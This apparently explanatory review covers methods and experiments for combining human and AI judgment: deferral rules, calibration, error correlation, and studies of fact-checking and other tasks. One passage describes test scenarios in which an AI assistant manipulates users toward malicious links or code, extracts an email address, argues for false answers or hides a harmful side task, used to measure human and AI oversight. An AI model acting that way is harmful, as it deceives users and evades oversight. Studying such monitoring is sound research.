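
A small training set can force a similar compromise. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a human who always recognized five of ten types of object and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the team was 70.1% accurate after joint training and 62.3% accurate after separate training. With all the training images, joint training's advantage was about one percentage point, averaged over simulated humans who recognized different numbers of object types.

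That simulation also shows that an algorithm can learn useful deferrals to a much less accurate human. The human who knew five kinds of object was right only 55% of the time, while the AI trained on all the images was right 90.5% of the time. But the human's expertise was unusually easy to learn, because it was perfect for some kinds of object and absent for the others, and the AI could usually identify the kind of object.

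There are also practical reasons to leave a finished model unchanged. A hospital that buys an AI system usually can't retrain it. Mozannar and colleagues note that a classifier trained jointly with the deferral rule may be very inaccurate on the cases it defers, which would be a problem whenever no human is available to handle them.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an existing diagnostic model's confidence score and when to defer to clinicians. In UK breast cancer screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and an arbitration process settles disagreements. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that on a large set of past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this standard process without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians'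 workload by 66%.

Those figures compare CoDoC with clinicians, so they show only augmentation. But CoDoC was also more accurate than the AI alone in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis, which is evidence of complementarity. All these results come from stored records, and Google DeepMind described the medical settings as hypothetical.

A later study of liver scarring, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, applied the idea with a system other than CoDoC. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI was better at detecting early scarring. A decision model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%, depending on the test set. This study too measured performance on test sets rather than the effect on patients' care.

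Adding a deferral rule to a finished model can make the team less fair than either the model or the human, because the rule determines which of each member's errors remain. Measuring accuracy alone doesn't reveal this. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used separate training to combine a hate-speech classifier with a simulated human who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by about 23 percentage points. The difference was 3 points for the human and 45 for the team.

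### Several experts, and experts who change

Because a hospital usually has more than one radiologist, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, extended the 2020 loss by giving each expert a separate deferral output. If the earlier example had a second expert who is right 80% of the time, the outputs would settle at 0.27 and 0.12 for the two labels, 0.29 for the first expert and 0.31 for the second, so the second expert would get the case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed losses for a finished model, which they treat as one more expert, and proved that these losses can have both kinds of consistency.

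These methods assume that each expert's accuracy stays the same, but people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on how long the expert had been working and how many of their recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Compared with an ordinary rule, it raised team accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first expert, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning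 how an expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, although feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

A team with a strong AI gets little of this feedback. Mou and colleagues point out that if the team records the human's answers only on deferred cases and seldom defers, it can't tell whether a tired expert has recovered. One remedy is to defer some extra cases at random. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) use random choices of this kind in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, which presents a method for experts who come and go and whose accuracy changes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method's average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule. The guarantee improves slowly, since in general it takes about eight times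 as many cases to halve the guaranteed gap between the two.

Random deferrals also reduce accuracy when the AI is stronger. A team can avoid this by asking the human about those cases but using the AI's answers, though this takes just as much of the human's time.

### When useful deferrals are rare

When the AI is much more accurate than the human, there may be very few cases on which the human is the better choice. Suppose they make up 3% of all cases. Then 1,000 labeled cases include only about 30 of them. If the human is right on 60% of those 30, the 95% confidence interval is about 18 points either way:

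1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.18

The human's true accuracy on such cases could therefore plausibly be anything from 42% to 78%.

The decision to defer depends on the difference between the human's accuracy and the AI's, which is even less certain. If the AI is right on 50% of these cases and its errors are independent of the human's, the human's lead is 10 points, plus or minus 25. Narrowing that margin to 10 points would take about 190 such cases, or about 6,300 labeled cases in total. Deferring these cases to the human would raise overall accuracy by only 0.3 points (3% × 10). If the AI improves until the human has the same lead on only 1% of cases, the same margin would take about 19,000 labeled cases, and deferring would add only 0.1 points.

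That calculation assumes the team already knows which cases to examine. If it has to search for them, it may find advantages that don't exist. Suppose there are 20 groups of 30 cases, and in every group the AI is 70% accurate and the human 60%, with independent errors. In the group where the human happens to do best against the AI, the human will appear about 13 points more accurate on average. Deferring this group to the human would lower accuracy on new cases from it by 10 points. To catch such mistakes, the team has to test the rule on cases it didn't use to find the group.

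An algorithm needs less data if it assumes that the human's accuracy follows a simple pattern. For example, if it assumes that the human is equally accurate on every kind of case, it can use all 1,000 cases to estimate that accuracy. For a human who is right 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about 3 points. But the algorithm would miss any expertise the human has on a small group of cases.

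Another option is to choose which cases to ask the human about. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for doing this, designed to reduce the number of human answers needed. In the example above, a team that already suspected where the AI was weak could collect 190 human answers there instead of 6,300 across all cases. It would still need the correct answers for those 190, and it would learn nothing about weaknesses it didn't suspect.

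The training cases also have to be new to the AI. In their photograph experiments, Mozannar and Sontag trained a system with an older loss function, and it learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell to zero while the human's stayed the same, so deferring offered no improvement on those images. A deferral rule added to a finished model could fail in the same way if it were trained on cases the model had memorized. This is hard to rule out for a language model whose developer hasn't disclosed its training data.

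When a team gets a new version of the AI, it can reuse its old cases, correct answers and human answers, and only has to collect the new AI's answers. But the new AI will probably make fewer mistakes on those cases, so the team will have even fewer examples for learning when the human is the better choice.

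## Why calibrated confidence is not enough

A team that follows whichever member is more confident can be less accurate than either member alone, even if both give calibrated probabilities. A team could use this method to avoid learning a deferral rule, which takes many past cases with answers from both the AI and the human. Only a few of those cases may show the human doing better. Calibrating the two members doesn't require records of how they do on the same cases.

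### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions on which each agent, human or AI, gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. An agent working alone answers yes if its probability is above 0.5. A fixed rule answers yes or no using only the agents' probabilities, and it always gives the same answer to the same probabilities.

The paper calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the cases are. This is a much lower bar than complementarity, which requires being more accurate than the most accurate agent. Yet the paper proves that every reliable rule always follows the same agent, except possibly when another agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Any other rule is less accurate than every agent on some set of cases.

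The theorem covers averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote, following the most confident agent, and deferring to the human whenever the AI's confidence is below a threshold chosen in advance. It doesn't cover the optimal deferral rule, which uses the human's accuracy on each kind of case. The rules the theorem covers take a separate probability from each agent as input in every case, so the result is stronger than Campagner and colleagues' description of it as being about rules that use only overall accuracies.

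### An example with 45 cases

Suppose two agents, A and B, answer 45 questions as follows.

| Cases | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes | Truth | Answer of the more confident agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes (right) |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | No (wrong) |

Both agents are calibrated. Each assigns a 0.9 probability of yes to 40 cases, of which 36 are yes, and a 0.2 probability to five cases, of which one is yes. Each agent alone is right on 40 of the 45.

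A probability of 0.2 means 80% confidence in no, so when the agents disagree, the one who says 0.9 is more confident. Following the more confident agent gives the wrong answer in all eight disagreements and the right answer in only 36 cases overall. Averaging the two probabilities does no better, because the average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55, which also means yes.

Someone who knew the joint pattern would answer no when the agents disagree and yes when they agree, and would get all 45 cases right. The oracle ceiling is only 44 because neither agent gave the right answer in one case.

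The rule fails because A's predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time overall, but never when B says 0.2. Calibration measures an agent's accuracy averaged over everything the other agent might say. To settle a disagreement, the team needs to know how accurate each agent is when they disagree.

The rule can do worse than either agent even when both agents discriminate well. The agents here discriminate poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55. If we add 400 cases on which both agents are certain and right, each agent's AUROC rises to 0.96, but the rule is still right on four fewer cases than either agent.

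The problem remains even when the AI is more accurate than the human. Suppose A is the AI and B is the human, and add 20 cases to the original 45. The AI is certain and right on all 20. The human gives each a 0.6 probability of yes, and the answer is yes in 12 of them, so both are still calibrated. Out of 65 cases, the AI is now right on 60 and the human on 52. The rule is right on 56, which is better than the human but worse than the AI alone.

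### How the proof works

The proof builds a set of cases like these for any rule that doesn't always follow the same agent. For the rule of following the more confident agent, it goes like this:

1. Find probabilities at which the rule goes against B. If A says 0.9 and B says 0.2, the rule answers yes.
2. Create four cases with those probabilities in which the truth is no. The rule gets all four wrong.
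3. Add cases in which the truth is yes, so that both agents are calibrated. A can't tell 36 of them from the first four, and says 0.9 to all 40. B can't tell one other case from the first four, and says 0.2 to all five. On each added case, the other agent is certain of the right answer.
4. Count the right answers in these 41 cases. A gets 37, B gets 40 and the rule gets 37, so the rule ties with A and loses to B.
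5. Build a second set with A and B swapped, and put the two together. Each agent is now right on 77 of 82 cases and the rule on 74.

Peng and colleagues show that the same construction works for any number of agents and any such rule. This proves that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. A rule that fails on these 82 cases may do well in a particular hospital, but the hospital can't tell whether it will from the members' calibration alone.

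Certainty is an exception because nothing another agent says can change a probability that is truly 0 or 1. When a calibrated agent gives a probability of 1, the answer is always yes, even if the other agent disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest using this by having one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. If the AI is more accurate, the human would overrule it only when certain.

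Being nearly certain does not guarantee that a human is right to overrule the AI. Suppose a human feels certain in 200 cases and is right in 190. If the AI agrees in exactly those 190 and disagrees in the other 10, every overrule will be wrong. Someone who overrules the AI this rarely may still do well, but the team has to check whether more than half of the overrules are right.

The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues note that if the team reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging the agents' probabilities is never worse than the worst agent. In the 45 cases, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.098 for each agent to 0.076, even though it produces four more wrong answers. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

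### When errors are independent enough

Some methods of combining answers do come with guarantees. Peng and colleagues find that these methods either rely on the agents' errors being independent or use data on how the agents behave together. The classic example of the first kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

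Shi and colleagues measure a team's excess joint error, which is the share of cases where both members are wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. On their questions about overseeing AI systems, the excess was 9 points, which reduced opportunity by 9 points.

If errors are close to independent, a team needs very little data. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, assume that once the true label is known, the AI's output says nothing more about what the human will answer. The team's probability for each label is then proportional to

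AI's calibrated probability for the label × how often the human gives this answer when that label is true

In one example, a person mistook a distorted photograph of a bear for a dog. The AI gave bear a probability of 0.78, and the combined probability was 0.74, so the team kept the right answer.

On distorted photographs like this one, people were wrong 9.99% of the time, the AI 11.1% and the two combined 6.62%. Setting up the method took as few as ten labeled examples. The AI was slightly less accurate than the people here, but well above chance.

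Calibration still matters for this method. Kerrigan and colleagues made the AI more or less confident without changing any of its answers. The team's error rate approached the AI's when the AI was very overconfident, and the human's when the AI was very underconfident. When the AI was calibrated, the team made fewer errors than either the AI or the human alone.

### How much correlation a team can tolerate

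Steyvers and colleagues worked out how much a second member adds to a team when the members' errors are not independent. In their model, each member gives every possible label a noisy score, and the true label's score tends to be higher. A member's signal, *s*, is the true label's average score minus the other labels' average score, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A member with a signal of 0 is guessing, and a larger signal means higher accuracy.

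The noise in the human's scores and the noise in the AI's have a correlation, *ρ*. It is near 0 if different things mislead them and near 1 if the same things do. Their formula for the signal of an ideal combination can be rearranged as

*s*(team)² = *s*(AI)² + (*s*(human) − *ρ* × *s*(AI))² / (1 − *ρ*²)

The last term is what the human adds. It equals *s*(human)² when the correlation is 0, and falls to 0 when the correlation reaches *s*(human)/*s*(AI). This ratio is smaller when the AI is further ahead, so a lower correlation is enough to eliminate the human's contribution.

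The table applies the formula to a question with two possible answers and a human who is right 70% of the time.

| AI alone | Correlation at which the human adds nothing | Team if correlation is 0 | Team if correlation is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.78 | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 0.41 | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 0.32 | 95.8% | 95.1% |

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and image classifiers. At that correlation, a human who is right 70% of the time adds 1.7 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 75% of the time, and almost nothing to one that is right 90% of the time. Even with independent noise, the human adds less than a point to an AI that is right 95% of the time.

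The small gain in the bottom right corner comes from giving the human's scores a negative weight. Once the correlation passes the limit in the second column, a high human score is mostly a sign of noise that the AI shares, so an ideal combination subtracts part of that score. A real team would need very good estimates of the correlation to benefit from this.

Pairing an AI with a second AI may also work better than pairing it with a human. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between human and machine and 0.71 between two machines to predict when a human-AI pair would do best. With those values, if an AI is right on 90% of two-choice questions, a human must be at least 82% accurate to add more than a second, equally accurate AI. If the human's noise were independent of the AI's, 70% accuracy would be enough.

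### The evidence from images and abstracts

To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues applied four levels of distortion to 1,200 photographs and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The participants gave 28,997 answers and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, each tested after four different amounts of retraining, labeled the same photographs.

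People and machines often failed on different photographs. All six people who saw certain images labeled them correctly with high confidence, while at most one of the five classifiers did. Other images had the opposite pattern. Still, in 320 comparisons, human-machine pairs beat both human pairs and machine pairs only when the human's accuracy and the machine's were fairly close.

Using confidence made the combined human-AI answers more accurate. On the most distorted photographs, they were right 74.8% of the time when the combination used both the person's and the classifier's confidence, and 67.4% when it used neither. The classifier's confidence contributed more, probably because classifiers gave a probability for each of the 16 categories, while people gave only one rating.

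Yáñez and colleagues reanalyzed the photographs with their simpler regression method. Most of the classifiers were more accurate than people on the most distorted photographs, but adding a person to a team of one or two classifiers always improved the team's accuracy.

The same happened when neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models picked genuine abstracts. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but every team of models improved when a human joined it, and pairing a model with a human worked better than pairing it with another model. In this task, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams of models when the researchers used only the members' answers and ignored their confidence.

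These results come from teams whose members had similar ability. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the best language models available and chose test questions on which the models' lead was small, because a vastly superior teammate might leave the human with nothing to add. Their experiments therefore resemble the top of the table above more than the bottom.

Independence may also become less realistic as the AI improves. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that the independence assumption in Kerrigan and colleagues' method fails as the AI approaches the best possible predictor. This is probably because such an AI's probabilities closely track how ambiguous each image is, which also affects people's answers. The combined probabilities then become increasingly miscalibrated, and experiments on the distorted photographs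 were consistent with this.

### When one member's accuracy is uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the team knows how good both members are. Byun and Wilder asked what happens when it doesn't. In their model, a forecaster with a known record gets advice from an AI whose accuracy is uncertain, and wants a guarantee that using the advice will reduce squared error. Such a guarantee is possible exactly when

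*γ* < *δ* × *n*

Here *δ* is the lowest plausible covariance between the adviser's forecasts and the truth, *γ* is the highest plausible covariance between the two members' errors, and *n* is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any adviser with some known minimum of skill is good enough. If they are positively correlated, the adviser has to be better or the forecaster worse.

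Byun and Wilder compare the team with the human alone, so their result concerns augmentation. But the mathematics is symmetric between the two forecasters, so it also applies when an AI with a known record gets advice from an untested human. If the AI's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, *n* is 0.64. At a correlation of 0.9, *n* is 0.19, so for the same minimum human skill, the team can tolerate less than a third as much shared error.

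The condition is much weaker without this uncertainty. Byun and Wilder prove that if the team knows how both forecasts relate to the truth, it gains from any advice that adds some information. The team can learn this relationship from records of past cases that include both members' answers.

### Learning from both members' answers

With such records, the team could get all 45 cases in the example right. A gives 0.9 in 40 cases. B also gives 0.9 in 36 of these, where the correct answer is always yes, and 0.2 in the other four, where it is always no. So when A gives 0.9, the team should follow B. In the remaining five cases, A gives 0.2 and B is always wrong, so the team should reverse B's answer.

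Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. Choose a class of algorithms, such as eight existing image classifiers or all small decision trees.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which no algorithm in the class can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. The cases in a group look the same to the algorithms.
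3. Within each group, test whether the human's predictions still vary with the outcome, using their covariance.
4. If they do, fit a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the human's answer in that group. If they don't, the regression ignores the human.

Within a group of cases that a class of algorithms can't tell apart, predicting from the human's answer provably reduces mean squared error, compared with any algorithm in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between the human's answer and the outcome. The guarantee is slightly weaker if the algorithms retain a little predictive power inside the group. Suppose the correct answer is yes in half the cases, and the human is right on 70% of both the yes and the no cases. The covariance is 0.10, so the guaranteed reduction is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. An algorithm that can't separate the cases does best by always predicting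 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. Predicting 0.7 when the human says yes and 0.3 when the human says no lowers the error to 0.21.

The human doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI to help, either overall or within the group. Even someone who is usually wrong can help if their errors are consistent, as B's are when A gives 0.2.

### X-rays that look the same to eight algorithms

Alur and colleagues applied the method to readings of 500 chest X-rays by three radiologists and eight leading algorithms from a public competition. They treated the majority view of five other radiologists as the truth. The three radiologists diagnosed collapsed lungs about as well overall as the algorithms.

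All eight algorithms classified the lung as collapsed on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so none of them could distinguish between these patients, though the radiologists partly could. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't, which gives the following counts.

| | Right about a collapsed lung (of 106) | Right about no collapse (of 42) | Right in total (of 148) |
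|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists did better than every algorithm on these patients, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for anyone who always gives the same answer. The advantage almost disappears if we measure accuracy instead. Deferring all 148 X-rays to the first or third radiologist would gain one right answer, and deferring them to the second would lose nine.

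The radiologists' answers still contained information. Of these 148 patients, 72% had a collapse, but among the 35 whom the first radiologist cleared, only 49% did. If all errors are equally bad, that is barely enough to change the best answer for those 35. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the team should diagnose a collapse only when its probability is above 67%. It would then diagnose a collapse in all 148 patients if it ignored the first radiologist, but not in the 35 if it used the radiologist's answers.

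The three radiologists had no information beyond the X-rays, so they were making better use of the same images. In practice, a doctor who has examined the patient might add more. The results were similar for two of the four other conditions in the data, and there were too few cases to be sure about the remaining two.

### What the test depends on

In a second task, people guessed from photographs whether groups had escaped from a puzzle room. Alur and colleagues compared them with an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. But among photographs for which the algorithm made similar predictions, people's guesses were still related to the outcome. Although people were less accurate than the algorithm, their guesses therefore contained information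 that no small decision tree could extract from those features.

This conclusion applies only to the class of algorithms tested. The people saw the whole photograph, and an AI that also saw it might pick up the same clues. Alur and colleagues also point out that the groups can be hard to find when the class contains very flexible algorithms, and that the method assumes future cases will resemble past ones.

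Deferral requires more from the records than evidence that the human has information. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the deferral rule must estimate accuracy finely enough to identify the cases on which each team member is better. The more detailed the human's expertise, the finer these estimates have to be, and the rule cannot capture expertise that rests on side information.

The team also has to repeat the test when the AI changes. A new model may distinguish cases that the old one could not, and its predictions may already include information that previously only people could supply.

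## Three experiments that sent an AI's uncertain answers to people

Three experiments with language models tested the simplest deferral rule, which sends a case to a person when the AI's confidence is low. The participants were recruited online, and most had no expert training. Deferral added 1.6 percentage points to the AI's accuracy in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. In the third, deferral did slightly worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

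The three experiments are not independent, because Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them. He now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that started with an $11 million grant to combine human and AI judgment in overseeing AI. Researchers with that aim have little reason to understate what deferral can do, which makes the two weaker results more convincing.

### Checking the facts in AI-written sentences

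In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers rated every sentence, and their majority view was treated as the correct answer.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 runs. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

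The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies. They could search the web but had no special training in fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority view of the five or six people who rated each sentence 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. These were only 15% of the total but contained nearly half of the AI's errors, about 111 of 236. On these sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The gain from deferring them is the share deferred times the difference in accuracy:

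280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

That takes the team from 87.7% to 89.3%, the figure Jain and colleagues report. People gave about 30 more right answers than the AI on the 280 sentences. At the raters' average pace, collecting the votes for those sentences would take about 61 hours, or roughly two hours for each additional right answer.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences they used for scoring. This probably makes the gain look a little larger than it would be on new sentences. The exact threshold doesn't seem critical, since the team also beat the AI at a range of thresholds below 0.74. With new ratings collected later, the team was 90.3% accurate at the same threshold, but the sentences and AI answers hadn't changed, so this result doesn't show how well the rule would work on new sentences.

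People also decided which answers counted as correct. If the trained fact-checkers and the online raters made the same mistake about a sentence, the AI's right answer counted as an error. This could have favored the humans, especially on the hardest sentences.

### What to show people about the deferred cases

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth saw none of it. The table compares three of these groups. Its counts, calculated from the reported percentages, show how an average individual rater would do on the 280 deferred sentences. The AI got about 169 of these sentences right and 111 wrong.

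| What raters saw | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers replaced with wrong ones | Net gain over the AI | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 68 | 49 | 19 | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 71 | 35 | 36 | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 50 | 24 | 26 | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts replaced fewer of its right answers, but they also corrected fewer of its errors. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations also avoided replacing many of the right answers, and they did so without correcting fewer errors. A quotation can help a rater even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

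Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy on the deferred sentences (*p* = 0.023). With nine forms tested, one result this strong could easily be due to chance. Search results without the quotations made almost no difference. Raters who read two AI-written arguments, one for each verdict, scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below raters with no help. Offering to double people's pay if they reached 80% accuracy didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy either.

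Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with more people, to get enough votes per sentence for a majority. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and the team reached 91.3% accuracy. But people who had taken part before could join this run, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later round of ratings supports that explanation. By then, individuals without help were right on 74.1% of the deferred sentences, slightly more than the less practiced raters got right earlier with the search results and quotations. The team scored 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had the search results and quotations. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their own accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

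Deferral therefore kept its value as the raters improved, but the assistance didn't. Neither practice nor assistance made people more accurate than the AI across all 1,918 sentences. The raters improved on the AI's accuracy only for sentences where its answers were uncertain.

### Eight sets of questions with a much stronger AI

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result extended beyond fact-checking. They used eight sets of questions, covering facts that require a web search, long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, very hard academic questions and three kinds of deception. They dropped a ninth set because the AI got 98.3% of it right, which left people almost nothing to correct.

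The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The 420 participants again came from Prolific. They could use the web and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their answers may not have been fully independent of AI. The researchers set their thresholds on 40% of the questions and scored the results on the other 952, which avoided the main weakness of the threshold in the earlier experiment.

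On those 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best deferral rule scored 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone. The table shows why the gain could have been larger.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human majority right** | 390 | 85 (opportunity) |
| **Human majority wrong** | 266 (risk) | 211 |

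A perfect chooser would have corrected all 85 opportunity cases and gained 8.9 points. The actual rule used the human answer only if people's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. It used the human answer in nine of the 85 cases. Since the team got only four more answers right than the AI, the rule must also have replaced about five right answers with wrong ones.

The rule chose well when it followed people, but it rarely followed them. There were 266 risk cases, where only the AI was right, and 85 opportunity cases, where only people were right. To avoid lowering accuracy, the rule had to follow people at a rate at least 3.1 times as high in opportunity cases as in risk cases, and its rate was about 5.6 times as high. However, it missed 76 of the 85 opportunity cases. The AI's average confidence in those 76 was 0.70, about the same as its overall accuracy, so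 it didn't mark these answers as likely errors. Even the best threshold on the AI's confidence, picked with hindsight, would have gained only 0.6 points.

Three of the team's four extra right answers were to questions that required a web search, and the fourth was to a graduate-level science question. The correct option always came first in the science set. People picked the first option 38% of the time there, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions, so their tendency to pick it may have helped them.

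A net gain of four answers could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues based the size of their experiment on the larger gain in the fact-checking study. They estimate that an experiment like theirs would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only 5.4% of the time, barely more often than it would show a gain when there was none. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or a small loss.

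### When people do worse on the AI's uncertain answers too

Xu and colleagues examined the questions on which the AI was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of each set and the bottom fifth of the reasoning puzzles. On the 122 of these used for scoring, the AI was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for individuals without help and 35.2% for the majority answer among three people.

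Sending all 122 questions to the human majority would therefore have lowered the team's accuracy:

122/952 × (35.2 − 37.7) = −0.3 points

Sending each question the AI was unsure about to a single person would have lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. The AI got most of these questions wrong, but people did even worse on them.

For the deception questions, people and the AI read conversations or records of an AI agent at work and judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In some, the assistant tried to manipulate a user into clicking a link or running code. In others, it argued for false answers or carried out a hidden harmful task alongside a legitimate one.

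These questions gave people many chances to improve on the AI, making up 19% of the questions used for scoring but 33% of the cases in which only people were right. Yet none of the 39 measures of AI confidence that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC above about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. On the records of hidden harmful tasks, the AI was right only 59% of the time but remained highly confident. Recalibrating the scores could not fix this because right and wrong answers had much the same confidence.

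People and the AI did make different kinds of mistakes. In the conversations about links and code, people were better at noticing an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. A rule based on the kind of threat might have separated the cases people judged better from those the AI judged better, which the AI's confidence could not do.

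### Two suggestions, or a set of smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the AI's least certain questions. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of that improvement came from questions the AI answered correctly. On those, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, the rise from 19.3% to 24.6% was not significant. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

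In the other arrangement, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones on average. It answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and then combined the answers. This helped with questions that required a search in several steps, because people could look up one missing fact at a time. On 20 such questions, this arrangement got 55% right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone.

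The same method got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the supposed subject of the lesson, and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The AI could answer the smaller questions in cases like this confidently, so almost none of them went to a person.

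Neither kind of help made the team as a whole more accurate than deferring to people who had no help. The samples were also small, with 46 people testing the two suggestions and 59 testing the divided questions.

### Safety questions on which people and AI were nearly equal

The experiment by Shi and colleagues removed the AI's big lead, which was the largest obstacle in the previous experiment. They chose tasks on which a test model was right less than 70% of the time, and excluded many on which models were nearly perfect. Across all 3,957 questions, Sonnet led the human majority by only about three points, and the opportunity was 12.7%. The opportunity would probably have been smaller on a less selective set of tasks, since the AI would have made fewer errors.

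Some of that opportunity was luck, as with the hotel reviews. One set of questions asked which of two chatbot replies a particular user had preferred, without showing the earlier conversation. On the questions used for scoring, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and people 46.1%, so neither was clearly different from a coin flip. Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the person had given it would have scored 70.4%, but doing the same with two people flipping coins would score 75% on average.

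Shi and colleagues combined several measures of confidence, ways of calibrating them and pairings of people with AI. Applying these to each set of questions gave 260 combinations. For each combination, they chose the deferral rule that did best on the same questions used to score it, which should make the results look better than they otherwise would. Even so, the rules scored an average of 0.3 points below the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

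The results look better when all the scored questions are pooled. Sonnet was right on 67.0% of them and people on 64.6%. A rule that used both sides' confidence to estimate which was more likely to be right scored 68.0%, a small but statistically significant gain over Sonnet alone. This is consistent with the average of −0.3, which comes from comparing the rule with the better member on each set of questions separately.

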